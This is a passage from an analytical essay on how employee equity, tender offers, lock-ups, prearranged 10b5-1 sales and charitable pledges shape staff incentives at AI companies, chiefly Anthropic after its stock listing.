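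With $20 billion of FLY paper, converting the loan into shares eliminates the debt, so the shares are worth $570 billion in total. The existing holders lose by the change only if the lenders receive more than about 12 percent of the shares. But at that point the lenders have exchanged a $20 billion loan for shares worth $70 billion, which gives them a strong financial reason to hope the company drops its mission. The scheme therefore requires lenders who care more about the mission than the money.

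According to the chapter, the main obstacle is that such lenders are scarce. Start-ups can't sell securities to the general public, so they depend on wealthy people and institutions, only some of whom will accept a lower return for a social purpose. Replacing OpenAI's 2025 stock awards with cash would have cost about $6 billion, on top of what the company spent on chips.

As a listed company, Anthropic could offer such bonds to ordinary savers. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so it could also pay staff more in cash. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so not all of that cash is free to spend on staff. A rival could also keep offering equity to the engineers Anthropic wanted to hire.

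### Selling early, or choosing not to

An employee who sells all her equity no longer gains when the company's value rises. Tender offers let staff sell some of their equity, but they also make staff care about the price on the day of the sale. This approach also doesn't work for employees who don't want to sell.

In February 2026 Anthropic held a tender offer at a reported valuation of about $350 billion, and many of its staff reportedly chose not to sell. This could be a sign that they were there for the mission, since people working only for money might have taken the chance to become rich at once and left.

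An investor who expected the price to rise would also have made this choice. Those who kept their shares stayed exposed to the company's value, while someone who wanted to judge risky releases impartially would have done better to sell as much as possible and buy an index fund. Keeping the shares was also profitable. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* cites a CNBC report that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and by November the listing implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Shares worth $1 million when an employee kept them in February were probably worth more than $3 million by November, even allowing for dilution.

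There are also more ordinary explanations. Some staff may have sold enough in earlier years, or expected to sell on better terms after a listing. Some may have planned to give their shares away, and American donors who give shares to charity usually avoid the tax they would owe if they sold them.

Declining to sell is therefore weak evidence of commitment to the mission and, if anything, fits an investor's motives slightly better. Employees' later choices would help show why they held their shares. Those who sold heavily after the price rose were probably waiting for a better price, whereas those who gave their shares to charity had another purpose. A difference between safety researchers and sales staff in how many declined to sell would also be informative, because both groups could expect the same rise in price.

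### Lock-ups and sales planned in advance

A stock market listing normally makes shares much easier to sell, but Anthropic has limited how soon employees can sell theirs. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use a 10b5-1 plan, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, but Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

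An employee with $4 million of shares could therefore sell $400,000 worth on the first day and another $1.4 million worth after the results, if the price stayed the same. She would have to schedule the sale of the remaining $2.2 million.

The waiting period mostly stops people from trading on what they have just learned. An engineer who discovers a serious fault in a model on Monday can't sell on Tuesday, before the public hears about it. One adviser to Anthropic's employees told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. That might help safety a little by letting staff object to things they otherwise wouldn't have known about.

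Prearranged trading plans do less about dangers that develop slowly. Someone who fears that models will become unmanageable in two years has plenty of time to schedule a sale. The law forbids her to base a plan on important inside information, but a general worry about future models may not count.

Planned sales might also weaken the pressure to release a model by a particular date. Everyone who intends to sell in a tender offer wants a high price at the same time. When thousands of people have scheduled sales on different days, a release in March comes in time for only some of them. But the chance to sell 35 percent after the first results gives most of the staff a common date again, at least once.

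Lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, apply alongside these plans. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates that insiders and certain other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days, based on a version of the prospectus from before the company enlarged the offering.

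The founders have to wait longer. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth roughly $280 million but only 1.4 percent of their stake. They can't sell most of the rest for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

Because of the lock-up, the founders gain little from a release that raises the share price for only a month. But each still has nearly $20 billion that depends on the price a year later, so they are just as interested in the company's value.

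Anthropic also has a reason to discourage sales that is unrelated to its mission. The shares fell as much as 10 percent in early trading the day after the listing, which Gulf News attributed to fear of insider selling. Employees who sell quickly can lower the price for colleagues still waiting to sell, so a company that wants its employees to be financially independent of it has to accept that risk.

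### Giving equity away

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match their donations.

A billionaire who pledges 80 percent of his shares to charity still has a large financial interest in their price. If Amodei gave away that proportion, a 10 percent rise in the price would add almost $400 million to the value of the shares he kept and nearly $1.6 billion to the value of those he gave away. For most employees, the remaining 20 percent would be worth much less, but it could still exceed their salary.

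Donors may still want the pledged part of their equity to be worth as much as possible, and pledging could even make them more willing to gamble. Suppose an employee can have a certain $10 million, or a 60 percent chance of $20 million and otherwise nothing. If the money is for his family, he will probably take the certain sum, since a second $10 million would change their lives much less than the first. A charity that vaccinates children might use the second $10 million almost as well as the first, so someone who plans to give everything to it may prefer the gamble, which is worth $12 million on average. Fear of losing everything makes employees more cautious about their company's risks, and a pledge can reduce that fear.

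Employees who pledge to donate their equity because they care about strangers should subtract the harm a reckless release would do to strangers from the good the money would do. Selfish equity holders have no such reason to hold back, so the pledge is some reassurance about character. But donors can easily picture the gift and will get the credit for it, while the harm is uncertain and hundreds of colleagues share the responsibility. Having promised to do good with the money, they may find it particularly easy to believe that making more of it is right.

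Matching donations gives employees a stronger charitable reason to want a high share price. If Anthropic adds a share for each one that an employee donates, a $1 million pledge is worth $2 million to the charity. Until the shares are sold, a 10 percent rise in their price brings the charity $200,000 instead of $100,000. The match probably also leads employees to give away more equity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain.

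If a charity keeps donated Anthropic shares for years, its budget depends on the company's success. This would be especially awkward for groups that work on AI safety, because they might have to criticise a company whose shares fund their salaries.

Anthropic is creating a large shareholder of this kind. Kahawatungu reports that 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund will have more to spend if the company grows quickly.

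Founders can also give away shares and keep the votes. Amodei has permanent rights to vote 4.6 million shares, presumably ones he donated, that now belong to donor-advised funds. They amount to about 2 percent of his own holding. The donation has reduced his wealth but not his influence, which may be good for the mission if he uses the votes well.

OpenAI's staff needed the company's consent to donate their equity or transfer it in any other way. Without that consent, those who gave equity to donor-advised funds in October 2025 would have had to keep it. A company that was serious about freeing its staff from financial interest could promise in advance to allow any donation to an independent charity, including one from an employee who had criticised the company.
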